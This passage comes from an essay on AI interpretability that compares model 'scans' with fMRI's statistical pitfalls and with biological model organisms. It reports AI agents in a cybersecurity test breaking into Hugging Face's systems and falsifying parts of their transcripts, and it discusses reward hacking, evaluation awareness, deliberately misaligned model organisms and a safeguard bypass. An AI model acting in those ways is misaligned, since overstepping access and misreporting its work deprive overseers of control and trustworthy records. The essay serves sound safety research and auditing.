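Nanda's team changed its own work accordingly. It had already published negative results for sparse autoencoders on "downstream tasks", meaning practical uses beyond describing what is in a model. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that the team had moved over the past year from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress with experiments. Nanda opened a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in tests of Claude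 Sonnet 4.5, which had influenced him. The team was no longer mainly seeking a complete account of the model, but it still expected partial views to be useful.

In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the blogger James Henry (2026) quotes the team's admission that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of large models working as agents in complex environments. He applies this admission to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

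A scan would have been valuable here because it could have provided evidence independent of the agents' own account. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of "interpretability" or "activation". METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told it that the company's own researchers could not either. The incident shows that investigators were still far from being able to order a routine scan 15 months after Amodei's essay, but it did not test whether interpretability works.

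### The 2027 goal at the end of 2026

Anthropic's public safety roadmap does not mention the goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. The closest commitment, preserved in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), was much more modest. By 1 October 2026, the company would use interpretability in its alignment assessments and aim for "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had only "moderate confidence" in the parts of this plan that involved interpretability, compared with "high confidence" in the rest. It was concerned, among other things, that applying the techniques to a new model might take longer than the time available before release.

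On 19 October, Anthropic (2026) retired the goal in its current form while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models, included interpretability evidence. It had also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though "not as extensively as we had intended". Such tests are the main way to estimate how many problems an audit misses, so running fewer of them than planned makes it harder to tell whether the 2027 goal had been met.

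Anthropic's researchers have since described a change similar to Google DeepMind's. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused on "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". Over the past year it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words. It made this change partly because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models, which makes tests of what a model writes less informative and tests of its internals more urgent.

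Amodei's MRI combined a full view of the model with a reliable diagnosis. Both research teams have now made the full view a lower priority and are working on diagnosis without it. On the public evidence, reliable diagnosis is also still some way off. Nanda did not expect the J-lens to flag everything important in a model, and added that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar". Detecting most problems is a weaker standard, but Anthropic would still need measured detection rates to show that it had met that standard. When he reviewed the J-lens, Nanda asked for more data on its reliability and false positives.

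### What auditors can do with partial tools

Amodei offered the MRI mainly as a goal. The words "fully reveal" describe a machine researchers were trying to build, and he gave a range of years in which he expected something like it to arrive. The essay mostly argues that interpretability is behind and needs to catch up, which a reader would miss by taking it as a description of existing technology.

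Auditors can also benefit from tools that would be inadequate as a final test. In the example of 1,000 models, the scan flags 59 for auditors to investigate, including nine of the ten flawed ones. A false alarm takes up their time, but it does not lead to a wrong verdict if they investigate it properly. Nanda expects the J-lens to be useful in this way and wants to use it in audits of Google's Gemini models. In one of Anthropic's case studies, it produced words suggesting that the model had interpreted part of its input as a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in a text. Nanda would not have thought of that explanation on first reading, but an auditor who sees those words can test it.

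Some tools test for one problem at a time, more like a blood test than a scan. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect when the model exploits a loophole to get a high score instead of doing its task. People can often confirm such cheating by looking at what the model did, so error rates are easier to measure for it than for a general tendency to deceive. The company promotes its probes for real-time use at scale, where a probe with a specificity of 95% would raise 50,000 false alarms in a million honest pieces of work.

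Combining tests can reduce this problem. If auditors gave the 59 flagged models a second test with the same sensitivity and specificity, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would flag about 8 of the 9 flawed models and only 2 or 3 of the 50 sound ones. Roughly three-quarters of the remaining alarms would then be real. If the second test made exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share of real alarms would stay at 15%. Nanda expects the J-lens and natural language autoencoders to be correlated, because both rely on how a model represents words as numbers. When both point to the same problem, auditors should be somewhat more confident, but less so than if one of them and a test of the model's behaviour had done so.

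## Brain imaging as a precedent

Amodei's essay refers to MRI as a clinical test, but since the early 1990s neuroscientists have also used MRI scanners to study what people's brains do while they read, look at faces or make decisions. Journalists often described this technique, functional MRI (fMRI), as a way to see thoughts. Neuroscientists later found serious errors in such reports and in some of their own methods, and psychologists tested whether brain scans make readers more likely to believe claims. Interpretability is too new to have a comparable record, so the history of fMRI is a useful guide to how people might misread a "scan" of an AI model.

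### What functional MRI measures

Active neurons need energy, which arrives in oxygen-rich blood. An fMRI scanner detects the change in blood oxygen, not the neurons' own signals. Neurons can fire hundreds of times a second, but the blood signal takes several seconds to develop, as Miller (2008) explained in *Growing Pains for fMRI*, a news feature in Science. The smallest cube of tissue a standard scanner could then distinguish, called a voxel, was a few millimetres across and contained millions of neurons.

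The familiar picture of a grey brain with a few glowing patches comes from a long calculation. Nearly any task engages most of the brain, so researchers look for differences between tasks. A volunteer might alternate between reading words and looking at meaningless patterns while the scanner records the whole brain every two or three seconds. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) describes the usual next steps. Researchers average each voxel with its neighbours to reduce noise and map each person's brain onto a standard one. For each of 40,000 to 500,000 voxels, they then calculate whether the signal differed between the two tasks.

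In functional MRI (fMRI) images, researchers colour only the voxels where blood oxygen differed between two tasks by enough to pass a statistical threshold, meaning by more than they would expect from chance. A grey area may have been just as active, but equally so in both tasks.

### Reading voters' minds

*Brain Imaging* (Racine, Bar-Ilan and Illes, 2006) analysed 132 press articles about fMRI published between 1994 and 2004. Two-thirds did not explain how the technique works, and only 18% raised any scientific concern, such as its limitations. The paper classed 79% of the articles as uncritical, although this category included neutral reports as well as enthusiastic ones.

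*fMRI in the Public Eye* (2005), an earlier paper by the same researchers, named three tendencies in this coverage. Neuro-realism is treating a scan as proof that an experience is real. Their example, according to a press account reproduced by Bownds (2007), is a Boston Globe article that reported that high-fat foods activate the brain's reward centres, as if this were needed to prove that people enjoy fat. Neuro-essentialism is treating the brain as the person, so that "brain" stands in for "self" or "soul". Neuro-policy is using brain research to support a political or policy agenda.

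Brain scans also seemed to offer a way to learn what people felt without relying on what they said. In November 2007 the New York Times published *This Is Your Brain on Politics*, an opinion article by Iacoboni, Freedman and colleagues (2007). Three of its seven authors worked for FKF Applied Research, a company that sold fMRI-based marketing studies. The team had scanned 20 swing voters while they looked at pictures and videos of presidential candidates. Photographs of Mitt Romney produced activity in the amygdala, which the team took as a sign of anxiety. Voters who had rated Hillary Clinton unfavourably showed activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, and the team suggested that these voters were "battling unacknowledged impulses to like Mrs. Clinton".

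The authors also detected a feeling of connection to another candidate, Fred Thompson, that had not appeared in the voters' questionnaires. They took this to mean that Thompson might gain support, but it could also have meant that they had misread the scans. Amodei similarly wants to scan AI models for things their answers may not reveal. But if researchers discount a model's answers, they lose one way to find out that the scan is wrong.

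### Reverse inference

Three days later the newspaper printed a reply from 17 neuroscientists, which Neurocritic (2007) reproduced in *This Is Your Brain on Additional Critiques*. They wrote that it is impossible to tell for certain from activity in one brain region whether someone is anxious, because "brain regions are typically engaged by many mental states". Elizabeth Phelps, who signed the reply, told Miller that the amygdala also responds to intense smells and sexually arousing images.

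Russell Poldrack, who drafted the letter, had examined this error in a 2006 paper, *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* An ordinary experiment puts people in a known mental state and records which regions become active. Reverse inference goes from the active region back to the mental state. Its strength depends on how often the region is active in other states:

odds of anxiety after the scan = odds before the scan × (share of anxious people with an active amygdala ÷ share of other people with an active amygdala)

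Suppose a quarter of voters are anxious about a candidate, and the amygdala is active in 80% of anxious voters and 40% of the others. An active amygdala then doubles the odds that a voter is anxious, which raises the probability from 25% to 40%, so most voters with an active amygdala are not anxious. The numbers are invented, but they show how a region can respond reliably to anxiety and still be a poor sign of it.

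Marco Iacoboni defended the article and pointed out that most of his critics also made reverse inferences. Poldrack agreed and told Miller that the field needed to confront the problem. He gave the example of a widely cited 2001 study of moral dilemmas, which identified emotional processes partly from activity in regions that other researchers had linked to memory and language.

Researchers can use more direct measurements to check the label they give a brain region. Roger Tootell and his colleagues recorded single neurons in the monkey equivalent of a human region known for responding to faces, and 97% of them responded preferentially to faces. Tootell's later scans of people cast doubt on the label of a neighbouring region known for responding to places, suggesting that its neurons preferred edges. Interpretability researchers can also mislabel features, as with the "Texas" feature that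 turned out to respond to law and government in the state.

### The salmon and the statistics

Apparent activity in a brain scan may be a statistical accident. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) demonstrated this in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest, using a threshold that random noise should pass about once in 1,000 tests. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

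With so many tests, some false positives are almost inevitable. At that threshold, chance alone would produce about 8 in the salmon and about 130 in a typical human scan of 130,000 voxels. When Bennett and colleagues applied two standard corrections for multiple comparisons, no active voxels remained, even at a much looser threshold. Such corrections were already available, but according to *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), about 40% of a sample of 241 recent papers did not report using any.

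Vul and colleagues investigated a different problem, the remarkably strong correlations between brain activity and personality. In a study of 13 people, for example, distress at social rejection had a correlation of 0.88 with activity in one region. They doubted that such numbers were possible, because noisy measurements weaken any correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

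Reliability here means how closely a measure's results agree when researchers repeat it. Vul and colleagues estimated that it was rarely above 0.8 for personality tests or 0.7 for fMRI. With those reliabilities, even a perfect true correlation between personality and brain activity would appear as √(0.8 × 0.7), which they give as 0.74.

Vul and colleagues asked how the correlations in 55 brain imaging papers had been calculated, and received answers for 53. In 28 of the papers, researchers had searched the brain for voxels that correlated strongly with a trait and then reported the correlation in those same voxels. To show how misleading this is, Vul and colleagues compared temperatures on an Alaskan island over 10 trading days with the prices of 3,315 securities on the New York Stock Exchange. When they kept only the best matches, the average correlation was −0.87. They recommended choosing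 voxels with one half of the data and measuring the correlation with the other half.

Some neuroscientists disputed this. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) defends searching the whole brain as a valid, single-step way to identify regions where activity correlates with a trait. Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed the combination of small samples and strict thresholds. In a small study, only an exaggerated correlation is large enough to pass a strict threshold. He thought the inflation might be worse than Vul and colleagues had suggested.

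Corrections for multiple comparisons could also fail. In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested popular software by analysing scans of people at rest as if they had been doing a task. Any consistent "response" to the imaginary task was a false positive. In 3 million such analyses, methods that test each voxel separately kept false positives below the intended 5%, but methods that test whole clusters of voxels did not. Reimers (2016), in *Are FMRI Data Analysis Methods Reliable?*, quotes the paper's figure of "up to 70%" for the cluster methods.

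The press exaggerated this finding as well. The paper said its results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies, and according to Discover's *Cluster Failure* (2018), this led to many headlines implying that all fMRI was suspect. Nichols later explained that 40,000 was roughly the number of fMRI studies in existence. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) estimated that at least 10% of 23,000 published studies had used the most problematic setting. That is at least 2,300 studies, but it falls far short of refuting the whole field.

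### Whether pictures persuade

Many critics assumed that brain images were persuasive in themselves, and an early experiment supported that assumption. David McCabe and Alan Castel (2008) gave 156 students mock news articles with bad arguments. One article concluded that watching television improves arithmetic because both activities engage the temporal lobes. Some students saw only the text, and others also saw a brain image or a bar chart. Those who saw the brain image rated the scientific reasoning more highly, even though it added no relevant information. Miller's feature described the result under the headline "Don't be seduced by the brain".

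Other psychologists had trouble reproducing McCabe and Castel's result. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran 10 experiments with nearly 2,000 people. After combining their data with the original data, they concluded that a brain image had little or no influence. Cayce Hook and Martha Farah did not find the effect either, and Farah told Munoz (2013) that on this question "we are reassured".

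Brain images may influence people in some narrow circumstances. *Fooled By the Brain* (Schweitzer, Baker and Risko, 2013) found no bias from them in four experiments. In a fifth, people could compare a brain image directly with other graphics of brain data, and the brain image had an advantage. Newspaper readers rarely see several versions of the same figure, so this result is weak support for the idea that a brain picture makes them believe an article.

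### Whether words persuade

The evidence about text is stronger. Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by an explanation. Good explanations gave a reason for the phenomenon, and bad ones only restated it. Half of the explanations also included neuroscience that was irrelevant to their logic. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* describes this design, which Weisberg's team used with 81 novices and in two further experiments.

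Experts and non-experts both preferred good explanations. But novices and students in a neuroscience course found explanations with irrelevant neuroscience more satisfying than those without it, according to an abstract reproduced by Nyhan. The effect was especially large for bad explanations, whose faults became harder to notice.

*Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports that, in a follow-up by Weisberg and other colleagues, the effect of the neuroscience depended on neither length nor jargon. The added length could have explained the effect, because people tend to prefer longer explanations, as *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* notes.

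These results fit together if the mention of the brain impresses readers and a picture adds little to it. Hook suggested to Munoz that neuroscience may have a special persuasive power that does not come from the images. This suggests that critics of interpretability announcements should pay more attention to the wording than to the diagrams. However, Weisberg's participants rated how satisfying an explanation was, which is different from believing a claim, and the added text was irrelevant information rather than a metaphor. Only experiments on descriptions of AI can establish whether talk of scans and microscopes has a similar effect.

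Readers' existing opinions also affect how they judge neuroscience. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, had people read a newspaper article about an invented neuroscience study. Participants judged the study sound if its result agreed with their beliefs and criticised it if not. If this also holds for AI, a "brain scan" of a model could reassure readers who already trust AI companies and leave others unmoved.

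### Dead salmon in AI

Interpretability researchers can run their own version of the dead salmon experiment by analysing a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, as if it had been trained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes such a test on BERT, an older language model. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomised BERT and looked for activations that correlated with whether a review was positive or negative. Some of the correlations passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A probe, a small classifier like Goodfire's, also did better than guessing.

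Even an untrained network computes different numbers for "wonderful" and "dreadful", and a probe can learn to use the difference. The information is in the activations because it was in the text. It is a mistake, close to reverse inference, to conclude from the probe's success that the network itself works out whether a review is positive.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. Thomas Heap and colleagues found that they yield apparently interpretable features even in untrained language models. The main result is in the title of their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The metrics typically measure how well a short description of a feature predicts when it will be active. Even an untrained network can have features that respond to one particular word,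 and such features are easy to describe.

This weakens some of the evidence for better "microscopes". Larger transcoders did better on automated tests of interpretability, but a feature may score well without playing any part in what a model has learned. Features in trained models are not necessarily illusions, though. The swap that made Claude answer "Sacramento" could not have worked on an untrained network, which has not learned any state capitals.

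But interventions can mislead too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites researchers who obtained explanations from random networks even with causal methods. Trained networks often contain several pathways that could each produce the same answer. If researchers disable one and another takes over, they may wrongly conclude that the first did nothing. The paper recommends more targeted interventions and notes that swapping one internal state for another, much as in the Sacramento experiment, distinguishes rival explanations better than removing parts does. Two incompatible explanations can still both pass a swapping test.

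In interpretability, the counterpart to the salmon researchers' remedy is to analyse a randomised copy of the network in the same way and see how much of the finding remains. If the real network were no different from 20 random copies, its result would have at most a 1 in 21 chance of beating all of theirs. Some versions of this check take no more computation than running the model once. The paper exempts exploratory work meant to suggest hypotheses, but people outside the laboratory can easily mistake a hypothesis for a finding.

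### What AI researchers can do that neuroscientists cannot

In most respects, interpretability researchers have far better access to their subject than neuroscientists do:

| | Functional MRI | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Blood oxygen, across millions of neurons and several seconds | Any activation, directly |
| Repetition | Results vary from one session to the next | The same input gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences |
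| Intervention | Magnetic fields can disrupt a region of the human brain | Researchers can change any activation and run the model again |
| Comparison with no relevant activity | A dead salmon, or people at rest | The same network with random weights |

Researchers can repeat a model's computation exactly, so they largely avoid the measurement noise that fMRI researchers could only reduce. In the formula used by Vul and colleagues, the reliability of a recorded activation would be almost 1, so noise would hardly weaken a correlation. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that small changes to the input or the experimental set-up can greatly alter the explanations researchers obtain.

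Complete access to a model's internals also worsens the multiple-comparisons problem that the salmon experiment demonstrated. If researchers tested each of the 30 million features in Anthropic's largest transcoder for a link to dishonest answers, using the salmon experiment's threshold, about 30,000 would pass by chance. Researchers can deal with this more easily than neuroscientists could, because they don't need new volunteers or scanner time to collect more data. They can choose features with one set of prompts and test them on thousands of others, following the approach Vul and colleagues recommended for brain scans.

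Abundant data also makes reverse inferences easier to check in AI models than in brains. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" is active while a model answers a customer. The model may not be deceiving the customer, because the feature might also be active when it summarises a detective novel or warns someone about fraud. AI researchers can run the model on a million ordinary texts and count how often the feature is active, whereas neuroscientists struggle to find out how often the amygdala is active in people who are not anxious.

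To complete the calculation, AI researchers also need to know how often the feature is active when a model is deceiving someone. Neuroscientists can make volunteers anxious with pictures of spiders and hypodermic needles, and Poldrack hoped to compare the resulting patterns of brain activity with those produced by a candidate's photograph. AI researchers can instruct or train a model to lie, but they do not know whether unprompted deception would look the same inside the model.

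## Biology and systems that are "grown"

Some interpretability researchers compare their work to biology as a whole. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku is titled *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and the company's public announcement included "A tour of AI biology". In January 2026 MIT Technology Review published a feature on researchers who study language models as biologists study organisms. Joshua Batson of Anthropic told the magazine, "This is very much a biological type of analysis," and added that it was "not like math or physics". Futurism retold the story and repeated Batson's comparison to biology.

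Futurism also likened the same work to a doctor's MRI. TechSpot's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* said that researchers were treating models "more like alien beings than computer programs". Chris Olah had already made a similar comparison in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He said that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could do what these models do, everybody would be trying to find out how.

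### Scaffold, light and trellis

These comparisons are based on the idea that developers grow models more than they build them. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, Olah describes a model's architecture as a scaffold and its training objective as a light. In this metaphor, circuits start random, grow along the scaffold towards the light, and become an "almost biological entity or organism".

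Amodei credited the phrase "grown more than they are built" to Olah and compared training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. A gardener chooses the species, the trellis and the amount of water, but cannot predict the plant's exact shape. Developers likewise choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but the mechanisms "emerge organically from these ingredients". He also mentioned economies and snowflakes as systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, so his point does not depend on models being alive.

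Proponents of the biology metaphor argue that training, rather than a programmer, shapes a model's mechanisms, and that these mechanisms are intricate and reused for unrelated tasks. On this view, researchers have no specification to read, so they do better to observe, classify and intervene, as biologists do. Lindsey and colleagues support this with a comparison to evolution, which follows simple principles but produces "spectacularly intricate" mechanisms.

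### What developers decide

The way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers is good evidence that training shapes its mechanisms. Nobody at Anthropic wrote a procedure for adding 36 and 59, but the model runs two calculations side by side, one for the approximate total and one for the last digit.

Developers still decide much about what a model does. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude to put chocolate in recipes, even where it didn't belong. When they asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The researchers found that training had produced this habit by connecting features for ordinary cooking subjects, such as herbs, directly to that answer, a method they hadn't specified.

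The word "grown" describes what emerges during training, but it can hide what developers choose. In its tour of AI biology, Anthropic reported a "counter-intuitive result": Claude declines to answer by default and responds only when something inhibits that default. This sounds like an animal's instinct. But when Lindsey and colleagues ran the model without its usual chat format and asked which sport someone named Michael Batkin plays, it made up an answer, pickleball. The default appears when the model acts as the Assistant, the character that Anthropic trains to avoid such guesses. Anthropic mentions this training in its announcement, but a reader who remembers only the biology could think the behavior arose naturally rather than from a company's decision.

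Developers are still responsible for AI systems that are "grown". A plant nursery decides whether to sell oleanders and what to print on the label, even though it did not design their poison. AI companies likewise choose the data, the objective, the tests and the release date. Amodei used the metaphor but still called people "right to be concerned" that developers do not understand their own creations, and he asked governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices.

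A model's weights stay fixed after training unless its developer trains it again, but "grown" could also suggest that the model keeps growing after its release, as a plant would.

If training explains the mechanisms, researchers might learn more by studying training. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher interviewed by Quanta Magazine (2025), prefers evolutionary biology to neuroscience as a guide. She adapts a saying by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." Stochastic gradient descent is the standard procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training. Saphra has an advantage over evolutionary biologists, who depend on an incomplete fossil record, because developers can save a complete copy of a model at any stage of training.

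### One feature, many uses

Lindsey and colleagues found that the model reused a feature from its addition circuit, the one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, when it read a table of astronomical observations. Each observation lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest had begun at 6 minutes past the hour, so the model predicted that it would end at 45 minutes past.

The feature was also active in lists of academic references. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so its 36th volume appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model changed the year to 1998, as expected if the feature was doing the sum. This is strong evidence that the model uses the same mechanism in very different settings.

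A second parallel with biology is weaker. In the Dallas example, Claude reached "Austin" both through Texas and directly from Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues note that biologists often find this arrangement, a "coherent feedforward loop", in living systems. But a graph with tens of thousands of arrows will contain many such triangles by chance. Olah raised a related difficulty in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), an informal note he advised readers to take "with a big grain of salt". Many of biologists' methods for studying such patterns assume that most parts are unconnected, which is not true of neural networks by default.

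Intricacy and reuse don't distinguish organisms from machines either. A pocket calculator uses the same adding circuit for a grocery bill and a tax return. Researchers could therefore try biologists' methods on a machine that engineers already understand.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out this test in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* on the chip from an early Atari games console. Engineers know exactly how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, performs an operation such as adding two numbers, stores the result and repeats. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of the arithmetic unit.

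The researchers used a simulation of the chip that tracked every wire and the 3,510 transistors they studied. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. Then they applied standard neuroscience methods to see whether these would reveal the organisation that engineers already knew.

Jonas and Kording began with the wiring diagram, using an algorithm to sort transistors into several types by their connections. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflected a mixture of local and global wiring. They then disabled transistors one at a time by forcing each into its "on" state, and checked whether each of three games could still draw its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. But disabling any one of 186 others stopped only one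 game, so a researcher might conclude that the chip contained a "Donkey Kong transistor". They call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors perform simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that a particular game happens to need.

Observing the chip also gave the researchers misleading results. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last dot on the screen, although none of the researchers' five examples was directly related to brightness. When they averaged activity over whole regions of the chip, somewhat as fMRI does with the brain, they saw rhythms that looked like real brain signals but revealed little about how information moved through the chip.

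The methods found some true things. One analysis picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Another correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, where results build up, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. None of the methods uncovered the cycle of instructions or the hierarchy from transistors to adders, even though the researchers had complete data and could intervene anywhere.

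Interpretability researchers can make the same mistakes. Someone who had seen Claude's addition feature only in lists of references might have labelled it a "citation feature". But researchers also have some of the advantages that Jonas and Kording said would have helped. Jonas and Kording recorded only the first seconds of three complicated games, and thought their interventions would have been more meaningful if they had isolated a single operation. Interpretability researchers can give a language model a prompt that contains almost nothing except an addition. They can also swap one feature for another and predict the new answer, as in the Sacramento experiment.

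The study therefore weakens the last step of the argument for the metaphor. Biologists' methods may be the best available for a system without a specification, but they may still not be good enough. Jonas and Kording recommend first testing such methods on artificial systems that researchers already understand.

### Model organisms

Jonas and Kording called their chip a "model organism". Biologists use the term for species such as the fruit fly and the mouse, which they study partly to learn about other species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), the term became widespread with the genome projects of the 1990s, and the US National Institutes of Health drew up an official list in 2000.

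AI safety researchers use the term "model organism" for models that they have deliberately made to misbehave. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger compares this to biologists creating a disease in laboratory mice to understand it. Hubinger and his colleagues had proposed the approach in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023) because they had almost no strong evidence about the failures that worried them most, such as a model that behaves well in training and pursues another goal afterwards. The models with planted flaws in Anthropic's auditing game are also model organisms.

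How much a model organism proves depends on how much researchers did to produce the behavior. If they trained or instructed the model to deceive, they have shown only that a model can deceive. If it deceives after ordinary training, or despite training designed to prevent deception, they have evidence about how likely deception is in real products. Hubinger and his colleagues present these cases as points on a scale and recommend starting with heavy prompting and gradually removing it. They also hoped the results would inform policymakers, who need to know where on the scale a demonstration falls. *Three types of model organism* similarly distinguishes models that researchers build to contain a flaw from models that show how the flaw could plausibly arise.

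Some of these models are useful for the same reasons as fruit flies. Researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples could make it misbehave much more broadly, which surprised experts. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reproduces the effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, down from 32 billion. A smaller model is cheaper to study, and many more laboratories can run it.

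Biologists have reason to expect to learn something about people from mice, because the two species inherited many of the same mechanisms from shared ancestors. Two companies' models have no common ancestor in this sense. A model and its deliberately flawed copy share most of their training, but Nanda's doubt about whether planted flaws resemble natural ones still applies. Biologists face a similar difficulty when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they choose an animal because it has the right symptoms even though they cannot reproduce the cause of the disease, as they often do. A model that has learned to lie from examples of lying may likewise have the symptom without the cause that worries safety researchers.

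Olah suggested comparing similarities between unrelated models to convergent evolution, as when bats and dolphins evolved echolocation independently. Researchers have found neurons that detect curves in one image model after another, and in monkeys. They found another kind of detector in artificial networks before finding it in rodents. Olah took this as a sign that different systems arrive at the same useful ways of dividing up the world, though he called the idea "wild speculation" based on a few cases.

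AI models are easier to experiment on than animals. Breeders at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia standardised laboratory rats in 1906 so that results would vary less from one animal to the next. Researchers can copy an AI model, change a single feature in one copy and compare the two.

Philosophers of biology have warned against the opposite metaphor, which treats organisms as artefacts. Marcel Weber, whom the encyclopedia cites, insists that calling laboratory animals "tools" or "technological artifacts" is only a figure of speech, because even a heavily modified mouse is an evolved, living being. A language model is an artefact, so calling it an "organism" is also a figure of speech.

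### Molecules, organs and weather

The biology metaphor gives reasons for modesty, because biologists have studied cells for centuries and still cannot use them to predict most of what an animal will do. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) makes this kind of argument against explaining models from their smallest parts. It appeared in AI Frontiers a few weeks after Amodei's essay.

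Hendrycks and Hiscott think that large AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts that influence one another weakly and in complicated ways, and that researchers should therefore begin with large-scale patterns. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out some of what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If the explanation captured everything the model did, developers could presumably have built a far simpler model. They expect it to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

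Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field's record is poor. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished in another collection of texts. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model did one task, and their explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks has worked on. Researchers using this approach look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a broad property, such as honesty, and use those patterns to adjust the model's behaviour.

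The compression argument is convincing against a complete explanation that fits in someone's head, but less so against explanations of particular behaviours. "The heart is a pump" is a very short description of billions of cells, and doctors still find it useful. Kästner and Crook are also more hopeful in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They agree that taking a system apart piece by piece does not show how the whole works, but they think researchers could find out by coordinating several strategies, as life scientists do.

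Olah had answered part of the objection six months earlier on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He agreed that the most important questions concern a model's behaviour as a whole, and that his own approach was far from answering them. He said that biology includes molecular biology, the study of cells and tissues, anatomy and ecology, while interpretability so far has only "a microbiology of neural networks". He hoped for something like anatomy, with large structures comparable to organs, but did not think researchers could start there. Models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap, and he expected that researchers would have to separate the small structures correctly before they could find the large ones. He also thought claims about small parts were easier to check.

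Both sides appeal to rare cases. *Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay on an online forum, suggests that researchers should look for general laws of language models, much as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure. A commenter on the essay objected that a single rhyming sentence can sometimes bypass a model's safeguards, and that a theory that averages over millions of parameters would miss this. Hendrycks and Hiscott worry that any explanation simple enough to understand will omit such cases, while the commenter worries that researchers who ignore the details will never notice them. If both are right, auditors cannot rely on either approach alone.

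Events since May 2025 have supported Hendrycks and Hiscott in part. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both made it a lower priority to explain a model's mechanisms completely. But "roughly nonexistent", as Hendrycks and Hiscott described the returns from interpretability, is no longer a fair summary, because Anthropic's natural language autoencoders have helped to diagnose real problems in models before release. These tools describe what a model is representing without tracing its circuits step by step, which is closer to the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend than to the one they criticise.

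## Reading thoughts and tracing reasoning

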